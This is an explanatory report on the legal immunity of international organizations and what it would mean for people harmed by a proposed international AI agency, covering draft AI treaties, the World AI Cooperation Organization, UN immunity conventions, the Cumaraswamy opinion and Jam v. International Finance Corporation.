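# Legal Immunity and Accountability in an International AI Agency

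## Immunity, accountability and what an AI agency might do

An international organization is a body that states set up, usually by treaty, with a legal personality separate from their own, so it can sign contracts, employ staff and take on debt in its own name. Examples include the United Nations, the World Bank and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Most also have legal immunity, meaning that national courts may not hear claims against them. Someone whom one of them injures may therefore find that no court will hear the case, even if they could have sued a company for the same injury.

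Researchers, campaign groups and at least one leading AI company want an international agency for artificial intelligence, and in July 2026 states signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Such an agency would almost certainly have immunity, because most intergovernmental bodies do. How much outsiders would lose because of that immunity depends on the agency's work. A body that only holds meetings will seldom hurt anyone, but one that licenses AI models, inspects data centres or sells access to its own model could do a good deal of damage to people who had no say in creating the agency.

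### Why states grant immunity

An international organization has no territory, so its offices, staff and bank accounts are always inside some state, usually a member. *Using a Shield as a Sword* (Bradlow, 2017) gives this exposure as the reason for immunity. Without immunity, a government that disliked an inspection report could let its courts order the inspectors to hand over their notes, or let a friendly litigant freeze the organization's accounts.

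The other usual reason for immunity is equality among the members. Without it, the host state would have more influence over the organization than other members, since its judges would hear most of the cases and apply its law. Other members would also help pay any large award of damages through their contributions to the budget. The United States and China seem unlikely to both join an AI agency if either country's courts could overturn the agency's decisions.

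The earliest modern international organizations ran river navigation or postal services, and most operated without immunity. Bradlow dates the change to the League of Nations, whose officials received diplomatic immunity after the First World War. After the Second World War, the founders of the United Nations, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) gave immunity to the organizations themselves.

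According to Bradlow, two assumptions made immunity tolerable for most of the twentieth century. The first was that an organization would work in a country only at the invitation of its government and alongside its officials. An injured citizen could therefore hold that government to account, and the government could raise the matter within the organization. The second was that individuals had no standing in international law, so an injury to a person counted as an injury to that person's state, which could bring the claim. Bradlow argues that neither assumption still holds, because organizations now exercise authority directly over individuals, and human rights law gives those individuals a right to an effective remedy. The first assumption would fit an AI agency even less well than it fits a development bank. A bank needs a government's cooperation to build a dam, but people can download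 a model in countries whose governments never invited the agency in.

International organizations still have reason to fear interference. Klabbers, in *The (Possible) Responsibility of IOM under International Law*, a chapter on the International Organization for Migration, lists what members do to an organization that displeases them. They withhold contributions, delay visas for its staff, refuse landing rights to its aircraft or threaten to leave. In one case they ousted the director-general of the chemical weapons inspectorate, José Bustani. Immunity from lawsuits would have stopped none of this, so it protects against only part of the interference that organizations fear.

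### The kinds of immunity

Lawyers use the one word for several protections, and an organization can have some without the others. The examples here are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity from jurisdiction | A bar on national courts hearing a claim against the organization | A court dismisses a supplier's suit over an unpaid bill without looking at the bill |
| Immunity from execution | A bar on seizing the organization's property to enforce a judgment | The supplier wins in court, but no bailiff may touch the agency's servers or bank account |
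| Functional immunity | Immunity limited, at least in wording, to what the organization needs to do its work | The agency is immune over an inspection, but perhaps not over a flat it lets for profit |
| Absolute immunity | Immunity from every form of legal process, whatever the act, unless the organization waives it | The agency is immune over the flat as well |
| Inviolability | Protection of premises, archives and documents from entry, search or compelled disclosure | Police who are looking into a leak may not enter the agency's offices or demand its files |

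Waiver is the organization's decision to give up its immunity in a particular case or class of cases. It can be partial. When the United Nations waives its immunity from jurisdiction, for instance, the waiver never extends to execution of a judgment, so a claimant may win and still be unable to collect. The World Bank is more open to lawsuits than people expect of an international body, because lenders will not readily buy bonds from a borrower they cannot take to court. Bradlow points out that the Bank's founding treaty allows suits in any member state where the Bank has an office, has appointed an agent to accept legal papers or has issued securities, and protects its property only until a final judgment.

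The line between functional and absolute immunity is less clear than it appears in the table. Bradlow reads the UN's immunity as functional, because the Charter ties it to the organization's purposes. But the 1946 General Convention, which sets out that immunity in detail, covers "every form of legal process", and a judge who applies those words has little reason to ask whether the UN needed immunity for its purposes. In 1998 a US appeals court also held the Inter-American Development Bank absolutely immune from a suit to garnish wages, though the suit posed little threat to the bank's lending.

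An official's immunity is separate from the organization's. At the IMF and the World Bank, officers have immunity for what they do in their official capacity. If an AI agency's inspector hit a cyclist while driving to a data centre, the agency could waive the inspector's immunity to allow a criminal trial. It could also keep its own immunity, which would prevent the cyclist from suing it for damages. An inspector who sells a developer's secrets to a rival has probably acted outside any official capacity, but someone has to decide whether that is so, and the organization's lawyers will want to give their view first.

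### Immunity and responsibility

Immunity determines which courts, if any, can hear a claim against an organization, while legal responsibility depends on whether the organization broke a rule that bound it. An organization can therefore break the law and still be immune in every national court. Bradlow starts from the premise that organizations must comply with the treaties they sign, with customary international law and with general principles of law.

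For more than a century, Klabbers writes, lawyers gave hardly any thought to whether international organizations were accountable to outsiders. They assumed that an organization dealt only with its member states, and that people who were affected by its work but had never dealt with it could not have claims against it. That changed in the mid-1980s, when the International Tin Council, based in London, became insolvent and could not repay its loans. Several creditors sued its member states in the British courts and lost, on the ground that an organization with its own legal personality has its own debts. Klabbers remarks that it was perhaps no coincidence that lawyers began to pay attention because of large sums of money rather than the suffering of ordinary people. The ruling means that a claimant who cannot sue an AI agency will not easily succeed by suing its member governments instead.

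The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists that drafts rules of international law, responded with its Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations. Under these articles, an organization is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches an international obligation that binds it. Klabbers calls both elements, attribution and breach, "extremely difficult".

An agency might test a diagnostic model by its own procedures, which are sound by the standards of the day, and the model might still harm patients. In a national court, the patients could plead negligence. To show a breach of international law, they must first identify an obligation that the agency broke, and there may be none. Some lawyers rely on a duty of due diligence in such cases, but Klabbers finds the content of that duty elusive and its legal basis for organizations often unexplained. Attribution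 is also difficult because international projects tend to involve member states, contractors and other funders, any of whom may have done the damage. Klabbers calls shifting responsibility onto others "a useful strategic device".

A claimant can thus fail both because no court may hear the case and because the law that binds the agency does not cover what it did. An accountability gap here means a situation in which a party has suffered harm and no body can both decide the claim and order a remedy. A court that lacks jurisdiction leaves such a gap, as does an ombudsperson who finds for the claimant but can only recommend payment.

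### Four functions for an AI agency

Proposals for an AI agency vary widely. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorted them into four institutional models, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2023 survey by Maas and Villalobos that counted seven. For questions of harm and redress, it is enough to separate four functions, though one agency might well combine several: a forum, a standard-setter or licensing body, an inspectorate and a joint laboratory.

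The oldest and mildest proposal for an AI agency is a forum. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization where governments, industry and academics would discuss policy and begin to set standards. In May 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, backed a global governance body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Claims against a forum would probably come from its landlord and staff, but emergency powers would quickly expose it to other claims. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) would combine open consultation with rapid multinational action to suspend risky experiments, halt the deployment of models and freeze financial flows. A company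 whose accounts were frozen would lose money even if there turned out to be no emergency.

A standard-setter writes rules, and a licensing body decides who may proceed under them. The early draft treaties mostly focused on limiting computing power. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such plans, lists two more proposals, one from the campaign group PauseAI and one from Tolga Bilge, each with its own agency or commission.

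The most detailed recent text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants a halt to work on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with commentary, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses. A Coalition Technical Body would administer the agreement under an Executive Council that begins with two members, the United States and China. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need advance approval and may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could order a pause in a run that showed worrying capabilities. It could also classify areas of research as controlled or prohibited,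 which might end a laboratory's work immediately. A developer who broke the training limits without authorization would start at a disadvantage, because Article II presumes that such work aims at superintelligence.

Proposals usually model the inspectorate on the IAEA. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts an International AI Agency of this type alongside three other institutions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a multilateral body that would certify compliance through mechanisms built into AI chips and audit disputed cases. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals all depend on tools that do not yet exist in a form good enough for governance, so for some years inspection would require people on site.

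Scher and colleagues propose placing inspectors in the training facility, where they would have supervised access to all the training code and data but could not remove storage devices or data. The technical body could still request copies of the model, up to and including the finished version. It would pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments.

A joint laboratory would build AI itself, and this function currently has the most funding. Ho and colleagues proposed an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and a separate Frontier AI Collaborative to widen poorer societies' access to AI. Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025), writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, discussed a joint international laboratory as a response to the risks of highly advanced systems. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*,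 an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bottleneck in AI safety is enforcement and political will rather than research, and that a treaty with red lines, followed by an inspectorate, should come before a laboratory.

Of the proposals, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, comes closest to a commercial laboratory. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The project is modelled on Intelsat, the organization that states founded to own a global satellite network. Forethought chose that model because it expected AGI to serve mainly commercial purposes, as it explained in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the development, own the resulting models, sell access to them and share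 out the profits. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and host half of the computing power. Such an organization would have paying customers and property that a winning claimant would want to seize, so immunity from execution would matter. The companies it hired would not become immune merely by signing the contract, so some claimants might do better to sue them instead.

An AI agency's immunity would depend largely on its legal form, and the plans for European laboratories show that the choice is still open. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which urges middle-sized economies to build frontier AI together, cites both CERN and Airbus as precedents, although CERN is a treaty organization with immunities and Airbus is a company that anyone can sue. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for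 AI* favors a Joint Undertaking, a type of body under European Union law that would presumably answer to the Union's courts.

In December 2026, seven European countries launched the European Future AI Lab in Paris. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) describes it as a non-profit with €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and a start in the second quarter of 2027. If its founders register the lab as an ordinary non-profit under national law, it will have no treaty immunity.

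### What the draft treaties leave out

Neither of the two fullest recent texts has a clause on immunity or on claims by private parties. In the fifteen articles by Scher and colleagues, only states may raise a dispute, and the Executive Council settles it. No article gives the technical body legal personality, so it is unclear whom an injured company would sue. The inspectors who approve training runs represent the United States and China, and a court might well treat them as agents of those two governments, with the immunity of foreign states. The draft does protect one group, whistleblowers, whom states must shield from retaliatory civil and criminal actions. In the commentary, Scher and colleagues note that the United States could take over privately owned chips if it paid for them. The owners' claim for compensation would then be against the United States.

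Forethought's plain-English treaty expressly creates an intergovernmental organization and sets out its shares, votes and intellectual property. It does not cover immunity or what recourse a dissatisfied customer or an injured bystander would have.

These gaps are weak evidence of what anyone intends, since Scher and colleagues offer their text as an illustration and leave much of the detail to annexes, and Forethought calls its note work in progress. But such omissions would favor the agency over anyone it might injure. Immunity can be added later in several ways. The UN's members expanded on one short article of the Charter in the General Convention, host states sign headquarters agreements, and in the United States a 1945 statute lets the President extend immunity to an organization by designating it. A duty to settle outsiders' claims can also be added later, as it was in that convention.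 But the agency will press for immunity from its first day, while the people it may one day injure cannot press for that duty because they do not yet know who they are.

### Six claimants

Six invented claimants make the problem easier to test. They are illustrations only, and none of them describes a real dispute.

- (a) The customer is a shipping company that pays for access to the agency's model. The model makes an error in routing, and the company loses a large sum.
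- (b) The villagers live beside a data centre that the agency finances and a local firm builds. Their wells run dry.
- (c) The patients, who live in several countries, receive harmful treatment because their clinics rely on a medical model that the agency distributes free.
- (d) The evaluator works for the agency, testing models for dangerous abilities, and loses the job after a quarrel over a test result.
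- (e) The listed developer is a small AI company that the agency puts on a restricted list by mistake. Chip suppliers and cloud providers stop dealing with it.
- (f) The inspected developer opens its doors to the agency's inspectors, as its government's treaty obligations require. Soon afterwards its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, appear online.

Existing proposals could produce most of these cases. Forethought's project would have customers, and the Frontier AI Collaborative of Ho and colleagues would give people much like the patients access to models. Under MIRI's draft, officials of the technical body would test models, as the evaluator does. The villagers' case is the furthest from any current AI plan. It represents work that development banks do now and that an AI agency might do if it paid for computing in poorer countries.

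The six differ in law mainly in the type of claim each would bring. A private-law claim is one that individuals bring against each other, such as breach of contract or negligence. The customer has such a claim, and the villagers and the patients appear to as well. The evaluator's claim is about employment, which organizations commonly send to a staff tribunal. The listed developer is in a worse position, because only a public authority puts companies on restricted lists, and a rule that obliges the agency to settle private-law claims may not cover a regulatory decision. The leak could be treated as a private-law matter or a regulatory one. A company that lets another's secrets escape commits an ordinary private wrong, but no private company could have demanded the inspection.

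The inspected developer would also struggle to prove where its weights escaped from. Under an arrangement like MIRI's, the source might have been the agency, either of two governments or the developer's own network. The agency's access logs would help identify the source, but inviolability would keep those logs out of court.

The claimants also differ in what they could have done beforehand. The customer can ask for an arbitration clause before paying and refuse to sign without one. The evaluator can at least read an employment contract. The villagers may not hear of the agency until the builders arrive, and the patients may never have heard of it.

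## The World AI Cooperation Organization and the standard treaty immunities

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the closest that states have come to founding an AI agency by treaty. China proposed it and will host it in Shanghai. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), its founding agreement creates an "independent intergovernmental international organization". The terms of its immunity are not publicly known, but most organizations copy theirs from a few older treaties, so WAICO's will probably be similar.

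### Signatures and ratifications

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres attending. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Eight more countries, including Viet Nam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. By 9 November, the ministry's spokesman was counting 38 founding members, according to Cao and Sun's report for the Xinhua news agency, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). Konstantinos Magliveras, a law professor at the University of the Aegean who has written the fullest account of the agreement, expects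 the European Union will never want to join, because it already has its own binding AI rules.

Article 15 of the agreement requires three ratifications before WAICO comes into being. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November in a one-sentence decision, published in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Russia's government accepted it later that month and ordered the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government (Kazakov, 2026, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*), so China evidently keeps the record of ratifications. No third country appears to have announced its acceptance by early December 2026. If none has, WAICO does not yet exist in law. In November, the Chinese spokesman was still describing it as a body in preparation.

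Three is a very low threshold, and Magliveras is uneasy about it. WAICO's Council makes decisions by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. A meeting is valid if two-thirds of all members attend. With three members, two could hold a meeting, and if one abstained, the other could carry a decision alone. With 38 members, a valid meeting would need 26, and a decision would need 18 votes if all 26 voted.

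The early meetings matter to future claimants because the Council will adopt the financial regulations and, presumably, the staff rules and any complaints procedure. A few governments led by China could settle all of these before most of the founding members have a vote. A member that disliked the result could leave on a year's notice.

### What WAICO would do and who would pay for it

The agreement provides for two organs, the Council and a Secretariat, though the Council may add subsidiary bodies. Neither organ is a court, a staff tribunal or a complaint mechanism. Article 3 confines WAICO to civilian AI. According to Magliveras, WAICO is to run a platform that matches supply and demand among member states, help them build AI skills, and align their strategies and technical standards. It is also to encourage open-source development and promote global governance in line with the UN's work.

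WAICO is therefore a forum and standard-setter that also gives some practical help. Its functions don't include inspecting laboratories or putting companies on a restricted list, so the inspected developer and the listed developer would have nothing to sue it over at present. A supplier that the Secretariat kept off the matching platform might have a complaint like the listed developer's, though milder. Magliveras suggests that WAICO could issue legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty, which would move it towards regulation. The patients could have a claim if WAICO's open-source work led it to distribute a medical model.

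The customer's case is the most realistic because of how WAICO will raise money. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, which sorts countries into ten classes and adds another class for the least developed. Companies and individuals may also contribute if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. Article 9 also allows "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean paid services to members, non-members and other organizations. WAICO would then have contracts and income of its own. A shipping company that lost money on a faulty service would want to know whether any court could hear its claim and whether it could collect from that income if it won.

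### Clues about its immunity

The full text of the agreement is not easy to find in English, Chinese or Russian. Neither is a headquarters agreement with China, which China and WAICO may not have concluded yet. Magliveras does not mention immunity, legal personality or dispute settlement. This is only weak evidence that the agreement omits them, because he also does not discuss Articles 1, 4, 8, 11 to 14 and 16, any of which could contain such a clause.

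The practice of other organizations is a better guide. Smaller intergovernmental bodies usually settle their immunities in an agreement with their host, according to UIA's *International Associations Statutes Series*, and many have adopted the UN's practices by custom. The UN encouraged this from the start. United Nations' *Status of the Organization in the Territory of Members* (1947) reproduces a letter that the Secretary-General sent in December 1947 to the conference drafting a charter for a world trade organization. The letter drew attention to the General Assembly's wish to unify immunities as far as possible. The same wording now appears well outside the UN. In AfricanLII's *Annex I*, a host state promises a separate treaty body, called the Centre, immunity from "every form of legal process", and no waiver extends to execution.

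China already hosts another organization in Shanghai, the New Development Bank, which was set up by Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The headquarters agreement published by the New Development Bank (2022) covers the bank's "status, immunities, privileges and facilities". The preamble justifies these by the bank's need to function effectively, which is the rationale for functional immunity. China is unlikely to offer WAICO, its own project, much less than it gave the bank.

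### The standard clauses compared

Four texts show the range of immunity rules that WAICO or a later AI agency might adopt. The General Convention of 1946 covers the UN itself. A 1947 convention covers the specialized agencies, such as the World Health Organization, which are separate organizations with formal links to the UN. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), which is not a specialized agency, adopted the text of its own agreement in 2013. The World Bank's charter allows lawsuits against the organization more freely than the other three texts do.

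| | General Convention (1946) | Specialized Agencies Convention (1947) | IRENA's agreement (2013) | World Bank's charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Immune from every form of legal process | Same | Same | Open to suit in certain member states, though not by members |
| Property | Immune from search and seizure, and from execution even after a waiver | Same | Same | Immune from seizure by governments; creditors may enforce a final judgment |
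| Archives | Inviolable | Inviolable | Inviolable | Inviolable |
| Officials | Immune for official words and acts | Same | Same | Immune for official acts |
| Outside experts | Immune for words and acts on mission | Only where an agency's annex adds them | Immune for words and acts on mission | No clause |
| Waiver of the organization's own immunity | Must be express | Must be express | Must be express, and comes from the Assembly of members | Courts are already open for some suits |
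| Duty to provide another way to settle private claims | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The Centre for International Law's unofficial text of the *1947 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the Specialized Agencies* (1947) shows how the clauses work. Section 4 protects an agency's property "wherever located and by whomsoever held". In 1947 that chiefly meant money held in banks, but an AI agency could apply the same words to servers in a rented data centre and model weights on a commercial cloud. Section 5 would prevent a government from confiscating the weights, even after the model had harmed patients. Section 9 exempts articles for an agency's official use from import and export restrictions. Read literally, that would let an agency export AI chips despite a member's controls, though any government with such controls would surely resist that reading.

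Section 6 makes inviolable all documents "belonging to them or held by them". The words "held by them" would hurt an inspected developer, because once inspectors have copied its records, no court can reach the agency's copies, even though the information in them is the developer's own. The developer would benefit from keeping a complete record of what it handed over.

On paper this immunity is absolute, but Section 34 requires courts to interpret the convention in light of the functions that the agency's founding treaty gives it. A judge could therefore ask whether renting out a spare flat for profit, or selling a routing service to a shipping company, was part of an agency's work. IRENA's agreement has an equivalent clause, but the General Convention does not. This argument might not help WAICO's customers much, because WAICO's agreement makes revenue from projects part of its ordinary business.

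The clauses on officials are narrower. Under Section 19, officials of a specialized agency are immune only for what they say and do in their official capacity, except that the head of the agency has the full immunities of a diplomat. Section 22 gives the agency "the right and the duty" to waive an official's immunity when it would impede the course of justice and the waiver would not harm the agency's interests. The agency decides whether both conditions are met. The cyclist whom an inspector knocks down can still cite this duty, but no section imposes a similar duty on the agency to waive its own immunity.

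IRENA's *Agreement on Privileges and Immunities for the International Renewable Energy Agency* (2013) follows the same pattern with a few changes. The most important is that only the Assembly, where every member has a seat, may waive the agency's own immunity. This protects the budget, since no official can expose the agency to a large claim by waiving immunity alone. Waiver would also be slow, because an injured customer would have to wait for a meeting of governments, most of which would be voting on whether to put their own contributions at risk.

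### The duty to settle claims

Section 31 of the 1947 Convention requires each agency, in exchange for its immunity from suit, to "make provision for appropriate modes of settlement" of contract disputes, "other disputes of private character", and disputes involving an official whose immunity the agency has not waived. The General Convention puts the UN under much the same duty, which became the main issue when Haitians sought compensation for cholera. IRENA's version of the clause expressly includes disputes with staff and with other people whose services the agency has engaged. Those words would cover the evaluator even as a contractor.

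The duty is weaker than it looks because "appropriate" could mean arbitration, a claims commission or merely an exchange of letters, and the conventions do not say who decides whether a dispute is private. An agency might tell the villagers or the patients that it financed the data centre or distributed the model as a matter of public policy, so their claims were not private.

A claimant cannot enforce the duty either. Under Section 32 of the 1947 Convention, disagreements about the Convention's meaning go to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, unless the parties agree on another method. If the disagreement is between an agency and a member state, one of them must arrange a request for an advisory opinion, which both then accept as decisive. IRENA's agreement sends similar disputes to three arbitrators. Only states and international organizations can use these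 procedures, so the shipping company or the patients would have to persuade a government to take up the case. That government might be a member that helped to write the agency's policy.

The World Bank has no such duty because its charter allows lawsuits in some courts. Its annex to the 1947 Convention replaces the standard immunity from lawsuits with the charter's own clause, which limits the countries where claimants may sue but, on its face, not the kinds of claim they may bring. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, based in Beijing, is immune from every form of legal process, with a much narrower exception for cases connected with borrowing, guarantees and dealings in securities. Its bondholders can sue under that exception, but villagers whose wells ran dry next to a project could not.

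An AI agency that copied "the development-bank model" could therefore end up with either clause. The World Bank's version would give the customer, and perhaps the villagers and the patients, treaty text to cite in court, although courts have sometimes read such clauses narrowly. The Beijing bank's version would help investors in the agency's data centres and hardly anyone else. Both clauses exist mainly to reassure lenders, and an agency funded by its members' contributions would have no lenders.

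### Inside the UN, linked to it or separate

An AI agency could be part of the UN, a specialized agency or a wholly separate organization. The choice affects which states must grant it immunity and whether it must provide a way to settle claims.

A body inside the UN needs no new immunity treaty. The UN's agreement with Iraq on a Baghdad headquarters for its regional economic commission, held in the United Nations archive, states that the General Convention applied to the commission "by definition". The Convention would also apply to an AI office that the General Assembly set up. China and the United States are parties to it, as are most UN members, so the office would have immunity in both countries from its first day. It would also have the UN's duty to settle private claims.

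To become a specialized agency, an organization makes an agreement with the UN under Articles 57 and 63 of the Charter. To come under the 1947 Convention, it then sends the Secretary-General an annex that adapts the standard clauses to its work and, under Section 37, accepts certain duties, including the duty to settle claims. Each state must still declare that it will apply the convention to that agency. A state that has not done so owes the agency no immunity under the convention, though it may owe some under the agency's founding treaty or the state's own law. The United States never joined the convention and relies mainly on a domestic statute. The IAEA has a looser link to the UN, through a relationship agreement that does not make it a specialized agency, and its members grant immunity to the agency and its inspectors under a separate agreement.

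The annex matters most to people outside the agency because it can add protection for experts, as the annexes for the International Labour Organisation and the Food and Agriculture Organization do, or allow some lawsuits, as the World Bank's does. The agency approves the final text. Someone who wanted an AI agency to accept compulsory arbitration for users of its models, for example, could ask for it in the annex without reopening the convention.

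WAICO is, for now, separate from the UN. Its agreement invokes the purposes of the UN Charter and calls for cooperation with other organizations, and Guterres attended the signing, but this does not make it a UN agency. Its immunity will depend on its founding agreement, a headquarters agreement with China and any further treaty among its members. Those treaties will not oblige states outside WAICO to grant it immunity. If a French hospital bought a model from WAICO and patients were harmed, a French court would have to decide whether WAICO was immune under French law and customary international law. Lawyers disagree about whether custom gives organizations any immunity in states that have not joined them. Patients in a non-member state might therefore have a better chance in court than patients in Shanghai.

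Separate organizations also tend to acquire their immunities in stages. IRENA's founding statute came into force in July 2010 and left immunity to a later agreement, according to the director-general's note to the *Draft Agreement on Privileges and Immunities for the International Renewable Energy Agency* (2012). A committee of members negotiated changes to the draft, and the Assembly took up the finished text only in January 2013. The agreement binds only the members that separately accept it. A similar delay at WAICO would leave its immunities uncertain for several years in most member states, though probably not in China, the host. It would also give any members that wanted a proper claims procedure time to ask for one.

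### The UN's scientific panel and the Cumaraswamy opinion

The UN already has an AI body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly set the panel's terms of reference in Resolution 79/325 in August 2025. Its forty members serve in a personal capacity and assess research on the opportunities and risks of AI. The panel does not regulate anyone, so any harm its members cause would probably come from what they say. If they found that a company's safety tests were worthless, that could cost the company a great deal, and it might sue for defamation.

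The panel's members are not UN officials, who are immune for their official words, so their protection depends on whether they are "experts on missions" under Section 22 of the General Convention. The ICJ took a broad view of that phrase in its 1989 opinion on Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian who was writing a report for a UN human rights body. It held that Section 22 covers non-officials to whom the UN has entrusted a mission, and that their status depends on the nature of the mission, not on their administrative position. The protection applies even in the expert's own country, unless that state has made a valid reservation. The AI panel's members very probably meet this test, because the General Assembly appoints them to carry out a defined task for the UN, though no court seems to have ruled on the point.

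The ICJ dealt directly with experts' words ten years later. Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, was the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. In 1995 a magazine, *International Commercial Litigation*, published an article based partly on an interview in which he commented on complaints that business interests were manipulating Malaysian courts. Companies and others filed four defamation suits against him in Malaysia, seeking about $112 million in total. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, certified that Cumaraswamy had spoken in the course of his mission. The Malaysian courts declined to treat the certification as conclusive and let the first case proceed.

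In April 1999 the ICJ held, by fourteen votes to one, that Cumaraswamy was immune from legal process of every kind for what he had said in the interview. It noted that contact with the media had become standard practice for special rapporteurs and that the article repeatedly mentioned his UN post. The Court also said that national judges in such cases must decide on immunity at the outset, before the expert has to defend the claim itself. When the Secretary-General finds that an expert was acting on mission, that finding creates a presumption that courts may set aside only "for the most compelling reasons".

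Suppose a member of the AI panel tells a newspaper that a developer faked its test results, and the developer sues. If the Secretary-General certified that the interview was part of the panel's work, the suit would almost certainly fail, even if the accusation was false. Cases would be harder where scientists on the panel also teach, advise companies or post their opinions online. If one of them attacked a rival of a company they advise, it would be difficult to describe that as UN business. The Secretary-General would again be the first to decide whether the statement was part of the panel's work, and has a duty to waive immunity where it would impede justice and a waiver would not harm the UN.

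The Court treated immunity and compensation as separate questions, and did not say that the companies must bear their losses. It said that the UN might be responsible for damage done by its agents, but that such claims would have to go through the UN's own settlement procedures because national courts could not hear them. Instead of suing, the defamed developer would have to ask the UN to compensate it for the words of an expert whom the UN had just defended.

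WAICO's advisers could not rely on any of this, since the General Convention covers only people on missions for the UN. They would need a clause like IRENA's, which extends immunity to outside experts, or an equivalent in the headquarters agreement. Without one, a scientist WAICO invited to Shanghai to criticize a company's model might have to defend a lawsuit alone. WAICO's chief official could certify that the scientist had spoken on its behalf, but a court in a non-member country would have no treaty obligation to defer to that certificate.

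## Jam v. International Finance Corporation and commercial activity in the United States

In American courts, an international organization's immunity usually depends on the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945. For two decades the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, treated that Act as an almost complete bar on lawsuits. Indian farmers and fishermen persuaded the Supreme Court to reject that reading in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), though they still lost their case. The decision now sets the ordinary rule for suing international organizations in American courts, and it would apply to an AI agency that the United States joined unless the agency's founding treaty set a different rule.

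### The Mundra power plant

The International Finance Corporation (IFC) is the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies in poorer countries. In 2008 it lent $450 million to Coastal Gujarat Power Limited for a coal-fired power plant at Mundra, in the Indian state of Gujarat, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019). The loan agreement required the company to follow a plan for protecting the surrounding area, and IFC could withdraw its support if the company did not. Nearby residents allege that coal dust, ash and water from the plant's cooling system destroyed or contaminated much of the surrounding air, land and water.

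In 2015 farmers, fishermen and a local village sued IFC in Washington for negligence, nuisance, trespass and breach of contract, relying partly on an internal audit that had criticized IFC's supervision of the project. They could not sue at home in India because IFC is immune there, according to a case note in the American Journal of International Law, *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019).

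The district court dismissed the suit in 2016, and the D.C. Circuit affirmed the dismissal a year later. Both followed the 1998 decision about garnished wages at the Inter-American Development Bank, which had held that the 1945 Act fixed immunity as it stood that year. Circuit Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote separately that her court had taken "a wrong turn" in that case, though she had to follow it.

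The plaintiffs also argued that IFC had waived its immunity, because its charter, like the World Bank's, allows some lawsuits. But since *Mendaro v. World Bank* in 1983, the D.C. Circuit has read such clauses as a waiver only where immunity would hinder the organization's own work. A borrower can generally sue the World Bank, because few would borrow from a lender whose promises no court could enforce. Neighbors of a project are not borrowers, and the court thought their claims would threaten IFC's freedom to set its own policy. The Supreme Court left that ruling in place.

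### The Supreme Court's decision

The 1945 Act gives international organizations the "same immunity from suit" as foreign governments have. When Congress passed it, foreign governments had almost complete immunity. In 1952 the State Department adopted a narrower theory, under which a foreign government is immune for its sovereign acts but not its commercial ones. Congress wrote that theory into the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976. The Court had to decide whether international organizations have the immunity that foreign governments had in 1945 or the immunity that foreign governments have today.

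The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to one, that the 1945 Act gives international organizations the immunity foreign governments have today, rather than the immunity governments had in 1945. Chief Justice John Roberts compared the Act's wording with the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which gave all citizens the "same right" to make contracts as white citizens had and is understood to guarantee continuing equality. He reasoned that Congress could have granted a fixed immunity, as it did in another clause that makes organizations' property immune from search. He also relied on an old rule of interpretation that a statute referring to a general body of law adopts that law as it stands when a dispute arises. The State Department had tied organizations' immunity to that of foreign governments in the same way since 1977.

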